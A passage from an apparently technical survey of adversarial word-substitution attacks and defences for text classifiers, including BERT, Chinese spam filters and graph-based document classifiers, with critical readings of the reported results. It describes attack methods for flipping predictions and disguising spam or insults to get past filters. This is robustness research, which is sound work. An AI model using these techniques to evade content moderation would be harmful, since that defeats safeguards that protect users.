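Xu and colleagues report that ρ rose by an average of 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for distilBERT, while SP-Attack's success rate fell by 30.4 and 21.2 points. The gains in ρ are for training texts. On test texts they were 8.7 and 8.4 points, so part of the improvement is specific to texts the classifier has already seen. The difference is especially large on MR, where the defended classifiers resisted 99.8% of pairs from the training set but only about 80% from the test set.

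The table also shows that attacks can succeed often even when ρ is high. Defended BERT resisted 94.1% of the AG News test pairs, but SP-Attack still flipped a third of the texts. Accuracy on unaltered text usually changed by less than one point. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the defence also lowered the success rate of attacks that can change several words.

### A dictionary of replacements that worked before

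An attacker without gradients can instead learn from earlier attacks. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) built a dictionary of replacements that had flipped predictions before. They took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB, excluding names and common function words, and ran a modified TextFooler on 100 reviews containing each word. They scored every recorded replacement by how far it lowered the classifier's confidence, its LIME score, how often it had led to a flip, and how much it changed the meaning. The printed formula would reward a change of meaning, although the text describes a penalty. The score also rises with each later success and falls with each failure.

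Positive and negative reviews have separate lists, and one is not the other reversed. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" helps flip a positive review, but the reverse change does not have the same effect on a negative one. To attack a review, the program queries the classifier for the predicted class, picks the list for that class and applies the highest-scoring replacements until the prediction flips or it has tried 30. It then restores any word that did not need to be replaced.

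The headline result is a 99.70% success rate with 27.49 queries per text on average. It applies to one task, labelling IMDB reviews as positive or negative, and to a BERT classifier trained on 1,000 reviews. It also depends on how much the attacker has already learned:

| Attack on BERT | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary built on the target | 98.51% | 29.11 |
| The same, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.70% | 27.49 |
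| Dictionary built on a similar model | 97.73% | 31.22 |
| The same, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.29% | 30.01 |
| E2A, the closest rival | 99.36% | 39.26 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 106.73 |

The query counts leave out building the dictionary and the 2,000 earlier attacks, which would add about 55,000 queries at the same rate. Those attacks also used reviews from the test set, so the attacker had practised on very similar material. TextFooler's figure looks too low, since just ranking the words by deletion takes one query per word and IMDB reviews average 215 words. Enhos and colleagues may have counted queries differently or used shorter texts, so their numbers are better compared with one another than with those of other studies.

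Unlike SP-Attack, this attack usually combines several replacements. It changed 5.35% of the words, or about 11 in a review of 215. Five English teachers labelled 100 altered texts, and on average they gave 95.6 of them the original label. They rated the similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called the texts clunky or unnatural.

### Why would such words exist?

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, offer a statistical explanation. Their argument has five steps:

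1. The vocabulary is large, and most words are neutral, meaning that they are equally likely in both classes.
2. The training set is finite, so a neutral word may by chance occur more often in one class.
3. With enough neutral words, some will look strongly associated with a class. These are spurious words.
4. The classifier learns these associations, so a spurious word raises the score of "its" class.
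5. If a word in a text has a synonym that is spurious for the other class, swapping them moves the prediction without changing the meaning. Enough such swaps flip it.

For instance, "definitely" might happen to be more common in positive reviews, while "certainly" is not. Replacing "certainly" with "definitely" would then make a negative review look more positive to the classifier.

The third step can be stated precisely. Let V be the number of neutral words, p the highest probability that any of them has of appearing at a given place in a text, and D the number of words in the training set. (The paper introduces D as the number of texts, but its proof counts words.) Call a word spurious if the logarithm of its frequency in one class divided by its frequency in the other exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of words that are spurious for a given class is then at least

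V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The proof treats the log-ratio as normally distributed with mean zero, which is only approximate for rare words.

Suppose there are 10,000 neutral words, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and that a word is spurious if it is more than twice as common in positive texts as in negative ones. In a training set of a million words, each should occur about ten times. A word that occurs exactly ten times is spurious if at least seven of those occurrences are in positive texts, which is as likely as getting at least seven heads in ten coin tosses.

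| Size of training set | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of each neutral word | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of being spurious, from coin tosses | 17.2% | 0.04% |
| Expected number of spurious words | 1,719 | about 4 |
| Number guaranteed by the bound | 142 | fewer than 1 |

The bound is valid but loose. It is so much lower mainly because the proof replaces the variance of the log-ratio with a quarter of its value.

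The theory predicts that spurious words become fewer and weaker as the training data grow. Since σ shrinks with the square root of D, four times the data would double the paper's bound on how many spurious words must be added to a text to flip its prediction. This assumes a fixed vocabulary. If a larger dataset brings in new rare words, some of those will be spurious too.

The fourth step is an assumption. It holds for naive Bayes, whose weights are these log-ratios. Kuleshov and colleagues assert that it also holds for neural networks, but their experiments measure accuracy under attack and don't isolate the effect of spurious words.

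### The experiments behind "up to 90%"

Kuleshov and colleagues report that attacks that change many words or symbols, typically about 10% of them, can flip up to 90% of inputs. An earlier version, *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), made the same claim for text alone. In that version, the accuracy of naive Bayes fell from 87.9% to 9.0% on Yelp reviews and from 91.0% to 9.0% on fake news. The 2021 version required the wrong class to reach a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7, and in its main results the only figures above 90% are for DNA sequences. The DNA classifier had to tell mouse genes from sequences with half their letters randomly changed, and the attack could make only substitutions that leave the protein the same. In a separate comparison of search methods, beam search cut an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp to 5.9%, which would mean flipping about 94%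 of its correct predictions.

The table shows the share of correct predictions that the 2021 attack flipped in the main results, calculated from the accuracies before and after it:

| Task | Training examples | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 5,300 | 44% | 68% | 17% | 88% |
| Spam | 67,900 | 84% | 60% | 35% | not tested |
| Yelp | 560,000 | 49% | 65% | 63% | 48% |

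For DNA, with 100,000 training sequences, the figures were 90% for naive Bayes and 91% for both an LSTM and a CNN.

Some of the flips changed the text's meaning, as when "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest". But overall, crowd workers classified the altered texts nearly as well as the originals. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on Yelp and from 64% to 58% on fake news, and rose from 87% to 93% on spam.

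These results give the theory little support. Yelp has about a hundred times as many training texts as the fake-news set, yet naive Bayes and the word CNN were more vulnerable on Yelp, and the LSTM was almost equally vulnerable on both. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is a weak test. The DNA results are harder to reconcile with chance correlations. Naive Bayes used 256 features there, one for each string of four letters, and each would occur many thousands of times in training. Chance could hardly produce a large imbalance in any of them, yet the attack flipped 90% of the predictions.

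Kuleshov and colleagues also mention real associations. "Awfully" appears in both "awfully great deal" and "awfully bad", and dogs may come up more often in spam. A real difference between the classes, such as the one created by scrambling half the letters, would better explain the DNA results, and more training data would not remove that difference.

### Does the explanation hold for BERT?

Kuleshov and colleagues did not test a pretrained model such as BERT, and chance correlations may matter less in one. In naive Bayes, the weight of "definitely" depends only on how often that word occurs in each class. BERT has already learned from general text that "definitely" and "certainly" are similar, so what it learns about one from the labelled examples also affects the other. Chance imbalances in the two words' counts should then partly cancel out. But pretraining can also introduce other associations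 that more labelled data may not correct.

Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest more than one cause. Chance correlation should affect a minority of words, but 95% of BERT's vocabulary could flip a noticeable share of sentences. Displacement of important words explains this better. Among the strongest words, "online" is probably more common in technology news than in business news, so its effect need not be a statistical accident. Random word changes during training raised ρ on test texts for both models and all four datasets. This fits the theory, since random changes weaken any link between a word and a class, but they would also teach a classifier to rely less on any single word.

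The dictionary attack gives mixed evidence. Replacements gathered from BERT also worked on a word-level CNN and a recurrent network, with success rates of 96% to 97% before any practice. This suggests the models share some weaknesses, whether from chance or from real associations. But the most effective replacement for a given word differed from model to model. Enhos and colleagues do not specify whether the models learned from the same sample of reviews. If they did, the training data can't be the only cause.

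A more direct test would be to train the same model on several random samples of one dataset and compute κ for each version. Words that rank high by chance should differ from sample to sample and weaken as the samples grow, while words with a real association should stay near the top. None of these studies included that test. Xu and colleagues and Enhos and colleagues both used models of BERT's generation or older.

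## Graphs of words and of altered texts

A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. In research on flips, the nodes may be versions of a text, words or whole documents, and each kind of graph has a different use.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered texts | versions of one text | single changes | finding the smallest change that flips the prediction |
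| Words | words or characters | similar spelling, sound, shape or meaning | supplying replacements, or making a classifier treat them alike |
| Documents | separate texts | citations, hyperlinks or other links | giving the classifier context for each text |

An attacker or tester can build a graph of altered texts for any classifier, but a graph of documents matters only if the classifier takes it as input.

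### Versions of one text

The toy sentence has nine versions, and an edge joins two versions that differ in one word:

```
 thin charming 0.646  ---   thin pleasant 0.525   ---  thin delightful 0.711
          |                          ||                          |
slight charming 0.599 === [slight pleasant 0.475] === slight delightful 0.668
          |                          ||                          |
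 slim charming 0.711  ---   slim pleasant 0.599   ---  slim delightful 0.769
```

The drawing omits six of the 18 edges, the ones that join the two ends of each row and column. Only the version in brackets has a negative prediction, so the four double edges cross the boundary between flipped and unflipped versions. The original, at the top left, has no edge to the flipped version. The two shortest paths between them go through "slight but charming" and "thin but pleasant", respectively.

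*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) gives every edge a weight, such as the money or effort that a change requires. A path's total weight is the sum of its edge weights, and the smallest total weight of any path to a flip measures the classifier's robustness on that text. If each swap has a weight of 1, this minimum is 2 for the toy sentence. The minimum is also a certificate, because no set of changes in the graph with a lower total weight can flip the prediction.

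Greedy and beam search explore only part of the graph, so they can't guarantee finding the shortest path to a changed prediction. The A\* algorithm can, because it always continues from the version with the lowest total of the path length so far and a lower bound on the length remaining. In the toy example, no single swap lowers the sum far enough, so the bound at the start is two swaps. Such bounds are easy to compute for a linear classifier but can take a lot of computation for a large neural network. Kulynych and colleagues demonstrated the method on classifiers that detect Twitter bots and identify websites from network traffic, not on text.

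A graph also saves work because different orders of the same changes lead to the same node. Three swaps can be made in six orders, but all six produce the same text. In an example from the same paper, an attacker may raise or lower two features of a Twitter account by up to 30 steps each. Kulynych and colleagues bound the number of nodes at 4³⁰, which would take 36 years to search at one nanosecond per node. But that figure counts sequences of steps. The two features have at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct combinations, which a search that records visited nodes could cover almost instantly.

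### Confusable characters in AdvGraph

*Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGraph, a defence for Chinese text classifiers. People who want to get an insult or an advertisement past a filter often swap a character for one that looks or sounds similar, such as writing 智樟 for 智障 ("idiot"). Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, of which only about 3,500 are in common use, so a classifier will have seen many of the substitutes rarely or never.

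AdvGraph works in four steps:

1. **Join characters that sound alike.** Write each character in pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin, and join two characters if their pinyin is identical or becomes identical after removing one letter. This would join characters pronounced "zhang" and "zhan".
2. **Join characters that look alike.** Turn each character into an image of 24 × 24 pixels and pass it through a small neural network, which produces a vector. The network learned from 10,000 hand-labelled triplets, each made up of a character, a similar one and a dissimilar one. Training pulled the similar pair together and pushed the dissimilar pair apart. Join each character to the ten whose vectors are most similar to its own.
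3. **Learn a vector for each node.** The node2vec algorithm samples the surroundings of every node and trains the vectors to predict which other nodes appear there. Characters with many shared neighbours end up with similar vectors, even if no edge joins them.
4. **Give the vectors to the classifier.** One network reads the ordinary word vectors of the text and another reads the graph vectors. The classifier joins their outputs into one long vector and uses it to predict the class.

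The third step is meant to catch indirect substitutes. Spammers often write 崴 for 微, the first character of WeChat's Chinese name. The graph has no edge between these two characters, but their vectors can still be close.

Li, Du and colleagues tested AdvGraph on short film reviews from Douban and on user comments from the shopping site Taobao, half of which were spam. They used two classifiers, a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM, and compared AdvGraph with a spelling corrector. They also collected 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 negative reviews that real users had disguised. For the last row of the table, TextBugger attacked 1,000 correctly classified texts per task. The texts were about 40 characters long, and TextBugger made at most four changes to each.

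| | No defence | Spelling corrector | AdvGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on disguised spam | 61.8–63.0% | 74.3–75.8% | 89.8–91.6% |
| Accuracy on disguised reviews | 62.2–66.9% | 71.5–73.4% | 83.9–85.7% |
| TextBugger's success rate, both tasks | 70.3–76.9% | 67.3–76.3% | 39.2–43.0% |

The ranges cover both classifiers. On ordinary text, AdvGraph lowered accuracy by 0.2 points in one of the four settings and matched or improved it in the other three. Every disguised text was either spam or negative, so a classifier that predicted those classes more often would also have scored better on them. That is unlikely to explain AdvGraph's gains, because accuracy on ordinary text stayed steady.

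The spelling corrector helped with the users' disguises but hardly at all against TextBugger, which could query the whole system and find changes that the corrector missed. AdvGraph roughly halved TextBugger's success rate with the same query access, but TextBugger was not designed to defeat it. A harder test would be an attack that picks substitutes far from the original character in the graph, such as look-alikes that the image network failed to recognise.

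### One symbol for a cluster of words

Another defence replaces every word in a cluster with the same symbol before the text reaches the classifier. In the toy example, suppose that "thin", "slight" and "slim" all become "thin", and that "charming", "pleasant" and "delightful" all become "charming". All nine versions then become the original sentence, with a probability of 0.646, so no swap within the candidate sets can flip the prediction. However, the classifier can no longer distinguish "slight" (−1.0) from "slim" (−0.5).

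In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to typos. They allowed one edit inside every word, as long as its first and last letters stayed the same. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million altered versions. They built a graph of the 100,000 most frequent words and joined two words if they shared a typo. For instance, "at" and "aunt" are joined because "aut" could be a misspelling of either.

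The simplest encoding assigns one symbol to each connected component, which is a set of words linked by chains of edges. Any typo of a word then gets the same symbol as the word itself, except in rare cases involving unknown words. But chains also group words that nobody would confuse. For example, "at" and "about" share no typo, but they get the same symbol because both are connected to "abet".

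The researchers' second encoding balances two aims. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w, and let B(w) be the set of symbols that its typos can produce. The encoding is stable if frequent words have few possible symbols:

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

It has high fidelity if it keeps frequent words apart:

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖²

Here v_w is a one-hot vector for the word and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its cluster. Merging two single-word clusters with frequencies p and q therefore lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q), which is large only if both words are common. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most improves γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, with γ set to 0.3, until no merger improves it.

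The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks, including SST-2. The attack is a limited beam search, while worst-case accuracy requires a correct answer for every permitted combination of typos.

| | Ordinary text | Under attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computable |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computable |
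| BERT with connected components | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The worst case can be computed for the encodings because they shrink the graph of altered texts. With balanced clusters, 66% of SST-2 sentences had the same encoding for all their altered versions, and most of the others had only a few encodings to check.

Protection lowers accuracy on ordinary text by 10.1 points with balanced clusters and 13.5 points with connected components. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many texts attackers alter. By the averages in the table, balanced clusters beat plain BERT once attackers alter more than about 13% of texts, and beat the typo corrector above about 5%. This calculation assumes attackers can misspell every word, but few real messages contain that many misspellings.

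The loss of accuracy on ordinary text also depends on how densely the edges connect the vocabulary. In another test, an attacker could only rearrange a word's inner letters. Few words are rearrangements of each other, so the clusters should be much smaller. Connected components achieved a worst-case accuracy of 81.4% in this test, so they lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 4.8 points.

Jones and colleagues write that the framework extends easily to synonyms, but they did not test this. Synonym chains may do more damage than typo chains. "Cheap" can mean "inexpensive" or "shoddy", so a connected component could merge praise for a price with a complaint about quality. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out that the encoding ignores context, so it could not use the rest of the sentence to separate the two senses.

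### Edges compared with a plain list

The edges of a word graph contain the same information as a list of candidates for every word, so an attack that replaces each word at most once, directly from its candidate set, gains nothing from the graph. The graph can help only through indirect connections, such as the one between 微 and 崴.

The AdvGraph experiments don't isolate that advantage. AdvGraph's gains could come from knowing which characters are confusable, which a list would also provide, or from having a second network. A fair test would keep the second network but shuffle the graph's edges, and also train an ordinary classifier on texts with characters swapped using the list. Li, Du and colleagues report neither comparison, and they did not test BERT, whose general training might already cover some of the substitutes.

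A cluster encoding is fully stable only if indirectly connected words also share a symbol. If "at" must share a symbol with "abet", and "abet" with "about", then "at" and "about" must share one too. But balanced clusters, which separate some of these connected words, had higher ordinary and worst-case accuracy than connected components.

The same edges can be used for prediction as well as defence. Label propagation, for example, spreads known labels to neighbouring nodes. How well this works would again depend on whether neighbours behave alike.

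### Documents that share evidence

Some classifiers use a document's neighbours, such as the papers it cites, as well as its own text. Researchers call this input a text-attributed graph. A graph neural network first turns each text into a vector, then repeatedly mixes in its neighbours' vectors. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) distinguishes three ways to attack such a system: changing the text of existing documents, changing the links between them, and adding new documents.

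When a classifier uses links between documents, changing a word in one document can flip another's label. Suppose the toy classifier averages a review's sum with that of a review it links to. "The plot is thin but charming" (0.6) links to "the plot is slim" (−0.5), so the average is 0.05 and the first review has a positive probability of 0.512. Changing "slim" to "thin" in the second review lowers the average to −0.1 and the probability to 0.475, which flips the first review's label. Because the first review's text hasn't changed, its correct class hasn't either, and the usual doubts about preserving meaning don't arise for that review.

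*Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) produced this effect by adding documents. Its strongest practical attack used gradients to choose words that would mislead the classifier about neighbouring papers, then had a language model write texts containing those words. On Cora, a network of computer-science papers in seven research areas, accuracy fell from 86.5% to about 48% when the classifier represented texts by which words they contained. With a neural text encoder, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to about 78%. For a language model that read the papers and their neighbours directly, without labelled examples, it fell from 78.6% to 74.8%.

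In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead altered words in existing documents. Their attack, IMDGA, masks words in different combinations and measures the effect on the predictions for the document and its neighbours. It takes replacements from a masked language model and scores them by how much they narrow the gap between the two most probable classes across the same neighbourhood. If no replacement flips the document's label, IMDGA removes some of the links that support the current prediction.

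The table shows success rates when the text encoder is Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT built to represent whole sentences. CiteSeer and PubMed are also networks of scientific papers.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and links | 91.8% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Words only | 66.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| Words only, replacements scored on one document | 37.0% | 41.2% | 32.8% |
| Words only, random words replaced | 29.5% | 32.9% | 23.8% |

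Scoring replacements across the neighbourhood appears to add 21 to 29 points. This is the most direct evidence that information from a graph helps an attack choose words, but the comparison also changed the score itself, from the drop in one probability in the single-document version to the gap between two in the full version. The result is also surprising, because success depends only on the target document, so scoring the effect on that document should work well. Fan and colleagues count flips of the target, so their success rates don't show how often an edit flipped an unaltered neighbour.

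TextHoaxer, which ignores the graph, flipped only 17% to 29% of labels with the same encoder. It also uses only the predicted class, whereas IMDGA uses probabilities, so the difference can't be due to the graph alone.

Word changes may work only against the text encoder the attacker chose them for. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, ran TextFooler against a graph neural network with the MiniLM encoder, then gave the altered texts to graph neural networks with other encoders. The table shows the accuracy of these other networks on the altered data. History is a network of books on sale.

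| Encoder of the tested network | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, as in the attack | 57.3% | 50.8% | 63.3% | 84.5% |
| Word counts | 85.3% | 73.0% | 86.1% | 81.8% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 75.2% | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Because the word changes transferred so poorly, the benchmark's main text attack used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 40% of the test documents. Simple graph neural networks withstood this better than models that rely more on a document's own text, while several of the text-reliant models did better when the attack changed links. Lei, Yi and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between robustness to text changes and robustness to link changes. But their prompt required that the new text not belong to the original class. If the rewrites met this requirement, a classifier that changed its prediction may have been right, and one that kept the old label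 may only have ignored the text. These results therefore provide little evidence about flips as defined here.

More recent work changes text and links together. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to plan which part of a document's topic to keep and which misleading content to add. The agents test each plan on a surrogate graph neural network and revise it. S-GAP improved success by an average of 7.02% over the strongest earlier attacks against three classifiers that combine language models with graphs. It rewrites a whole text or adds new documents, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of a single word swap.

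## Predicting flips from a few labelled examples

Each flip label requires a query to the classifier, and a person may also have to confirm that the correct class hasn't changed. But generating altered texts takes almost no effort, so a tester might label a few dozen versions of a text and infer the flip labels of the rest. This is semi-supervised learning, which uses a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one.

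### Label propagation on a similarity graph

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, set out the version of label propagation described here. Each text is a node, and the weight wᵢⱼ of an edge measures how similar texts i and j are. Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, give a common choice:

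wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here xᵢ is a vector that represents text i, and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Each text also has a value yᵢ. For labelled texts, it is 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip. For the others, the method picks the values that minimise

E(y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

over all pairs of texts, with the labelled values held fixed. Giving similar texts very different values makes E large. Setting the derivative with respect to yᵢ to zero shows that, at the minimum, every unlabelled value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

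yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

This leads to a simple algorithm:

1. Give every unlabelled text a starting value, such as 0.
2. Replace all values with the weighted averages of their neighbours' values.
3. Reset the labelled texts to their known labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then predict a flip wherever the value is above 0.5.

For a small graph, one matrix equation gives the same answer: y_U = (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL y_L. W contains the edge weights, D has each text's total weight on its diagonal, and L and U stand for the labelled and unlabelled texts.

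Four altered versions of the toy sentence form a chain in which each differs from the next by one word. Suppose that every edge has a weight of 1 and that the tester has labelled only the two ends:

| Altered text | Known label | Value after propagation | Probability of positive | True flip label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slight but pleasant | 1 | 1 | 0.475 | 1 |
| slim but pleasant | none | 2/3 | 0.599 | 0 |
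| slim but delightful | none | 1/3 | 0.769 | 0 |
| thin but delightful | 0 | 0 | 0.711 | 0 |

If b and c are the two middle values, then b = (1 + c)/2 and c = (b + 0)/2, which gives b = 2/3 and c = 1/3. Starting from zero, the algorithm moves b through 0.5, 0.5, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.656 towards 2/3. Zhu and colleagues also describe the values as probabilities. A walker who starts at "slim but pleasant" and moves to a random neighbour at each step has a two-in-three chance of reaching the flip before the labelled non-flip.

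A literature search found no published system that propagates flip labels over altered texts, so this use of the method is a proposal with no test results.

### Close neighbours with different labels

The method wrongly predicts that "slim but pleasant" is a flip. It assumes that similar texts share a flip label, but a flip is by definition close to a text with a different predicted class. In the full graph of nine versions, the assumption holds for 14 of the 18 edges but fails for all four edges of the only flip.

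The assumption would work better where flips cluster. In a long review, changing one decisive word may flip the prediction regardless of the other words, and most neighbours of such a flip would be flips too. Errors would then concentrate at the edge of the cluster. The flips with the fewest changes are also at the edge, because restoring any one of their changed words undoes the flip.

Zhu and colleagues warn against trusting the graph fully. When they sorted handwritten digits into ones and twos, nearly all the values were close to 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 put most digits in one class. The ranking was still useful, and accuracy improved greatly once they adjusted the cut-off to match the expected share of each class. In the nine-version graph, with only the flip and the original labelled, "slim but pleasant" and "slight but delightful" both receive 0.6, though neither is a flip. If the tester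 expects one altered text in ten to flip, the adjustment raises the cut-off to 0.9 and removes both false alarms, but it still misses flips that rank low.

Better features could help with that, such as the target classifier's internal vectors, which may be far apart for two versions that differ by one word. But computing those vectors means running the classifier, which already gives the predicted class, so they can save human checks but not queries. To save queries, the features have to come from earlier queries, another model or gradients at the original text.

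Zhu and colleagues show how to add such outside evidence. If hᵢ is another model's prediction for text i and η is the weight it deserves, the averaging rule becomes

yᵢ = η hᵢ + (1 − η) · (weighted average of the neighbours' values).

HotFlip's gradient estimates could supply hᵢ. Flipping the toy sentence requires the loss to rise by 0.256. By HotFlip's estimate, the loss rises by only 0.071 for "slim but pleasant" and falls for "slim but delightful", so both texts get hᵢ = 0. With η = 0.5, their values drop from 2/3 and 1/3 to 4/15 and 1/15, and both predictions are correct.

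The tester can also choose which texts to query, and a natural choice is one with a value near 0.5, where the prediction is least certain. Querying "slim but pleasant" settles the whole chain, because the remaining unlabelled text then lies between two non-flips. On a path of 16 changes that crosses the boundary once, repeatedly querying the midpoint of the remaining stretch finds the crossing in four queries. If the path crosses the boundary several times, this procedure finds only one crossing.

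With so few labels, one mistake can change many predictions. If a reader decided that "slight" changed the meaning of the toy sentence, the label of "slight but pleasant" would become 0, and so would every other value in the chain. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) gives a similar example where one wrong label changes the predictions for a whole region of the graph. Franci and colleagues measured how strongly each labelled example influences the unlabelled ones in image and text classification. They corrected a third of the wrong labels, chosen by influence, and this halved the damage. A tester could likewise ask for a second opinion on the most influential flip labels first.

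### Predicting the margin to choose the next query

A tester with score access can propagate the margin instead of the flip label. The margin is the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class. In the toy classifier, it is the sum of the weights, and a negative margin means a flip. The ends of the chain have margins of −0.1 and 0.9, and propagation gives 0.23 and 0.57 for the texts between them. The true values are 0.4 and 1.2, so the estimates are rough, but both correctly predict no flip. Margins fit the smoothness assumption better than labels because they can change gradually where the label jumps from 0 to 1.

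Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, built an attack called BBA on this principle. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin of every untried version of a text and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The model measures the similarity of two versions by

k(x, x') = σ_f² · Πᵢ exp(−1[wᵢ ≠ w'ᵢ] / βᵢ)

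where 1[wᵢ ≠ w'ᵢ] is 1 if the versions have different words at position i and 0 otherwise, and σ_f² sets the overall scale. The attack learns each βᵢ from its queries. A difference at a position with β = 5 multiplies the similarity by 0.82, while one at a position with β = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.14. Two versions that differ by a single word can therefore count as close or distant, depending on how much that position has mattered so far.

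BBA works as follows:

1. Divide the text into blocks of consecutive words and rank the blocks by how much deleting each one changes the margin.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the queries made so far for the highest-ranked block.
3. Consider versions one word away from the best one found, and calculate the expected improvement of each, which is the average amount by which it should lower the margin below the current minimum. This favours versions with a low predicted margin or a high uncertainty.
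4. Query a varied batch of the most promising versions, refit the model and repeat. Move on to the next block when the block's query allowance runs out.
5. After finding a flip, use further queries to look for one with fewer changed words.

The blocks keep the computation manageable, because the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries. Lee and colleagues compared BBA with earlier attacks on BERT, giving it the same candidate sets as each rival:

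| Dataset and rival | Success, rival | Success, BBA | Queries, rival | Queries, BBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 57.1% | 77.4% | 367 | 217 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 84.7% | 96.0% | 346 | 154 |
| AG News, particle swarm | 67.2% | 70.8% | 65,860 | 5,176 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 97.6% | 99.6% | 1,672 | 449 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.1% | 99.6% | 712 | 339 |
| IMDB, particle swarm | 100% | 100% | 113,343 | 352 |

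PWWS and TextFooler replace each word at most once, while BBA can revisit its choices, so part of BBA's lead over them may come from its wider search. The comparison with particle-swarm search is better evidence that the predicted margins help, because that method also explores combinations freely. BBA matched or beat particle-swarm search's success rate with 8% of the queries on AG News and 0.3% on IMDB. These results measure how well the predictions guide a search, but they don't show how often a predicted flip label would be right.

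### Predicting which texts are easy to flip

BBA starts from scratch with every new text. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, instead trained detectors to predict which texts are easy to flip, including on a classifier the detectors had never seen. They label whole texts rather than single changes. For a text x and an attack that can produce the set A of altered versions, they define the minimum perturbation as

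δ(x) = the smallest distance G(x, x') over all x' in A with f(x') ≠ f(x)

where G is typically 1 minus the cosine of two sentence vectors. For TextFooler, they called a text attackable if δ was below 0.15 and robust if it was above 0.35. Since TextFooler can miss the closest flip, some of the measured distances may be too large.

The researchers ran TextFooler on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa with 872 sentences from SST-2 and 2,000 Twitter messages labelled with six emotions. For each model, they trained a small network to predict from the model's internal vector whether a text was attackable. They averaged the three networks' outputs to make predictions for new texts and for a fourth model, ELECTRA. As a baseline, they flagged the texts on which a classifier was least confident, using either ELECTRA's confidence or the average confidence of the other three models.

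The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are attackable and recall (R) is the share of attackable texts that the detector flags. The baseline column shows the score for the better of the two confidence measures.

| Texts to identify | SST-2, detector | SST-2, baseline | Twitter, detector | Twitter, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
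| Attackable on ELECTRA | 0.461 | 0.244 | 0.516 | 0.457 |
| Attackable on all four models | 0.281 | 0.110 | 0.435 | 0.300 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA but not on all of the other three | 0.130 | 0.165 | 0.236 | 0.222 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA alone | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The detector lost two of these eight comparisons, although Raina and Gales write that it did best in every setting. Its advantage is clear on texts that are easy to flip on several models, but it is much less useful for finding weaknesses specific to the target model.

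F1 also depends on how common attackable texts are. If a share p of the texts is attackable, flagging every text gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), or 0.46 when p is 30%. The Twitter baseline of 0.457 may therefore reflect little more than the share of attackable texts.

The detectors did not transfer to a different attack. When Raina and Gales tested them on BAE, a word-replacement attack that takes its candidates from BERT, the detector and both baselines scored 0.555 on SST-2 and about 0.58 on Twitter for texts attackable on all four models. The scores would be this similar if every method did best by flagging every text. How easily a text flipped under one attack was only weakly related to how easily it flipped under the other, with rank correlations in δ of 0.03 to 0.17.

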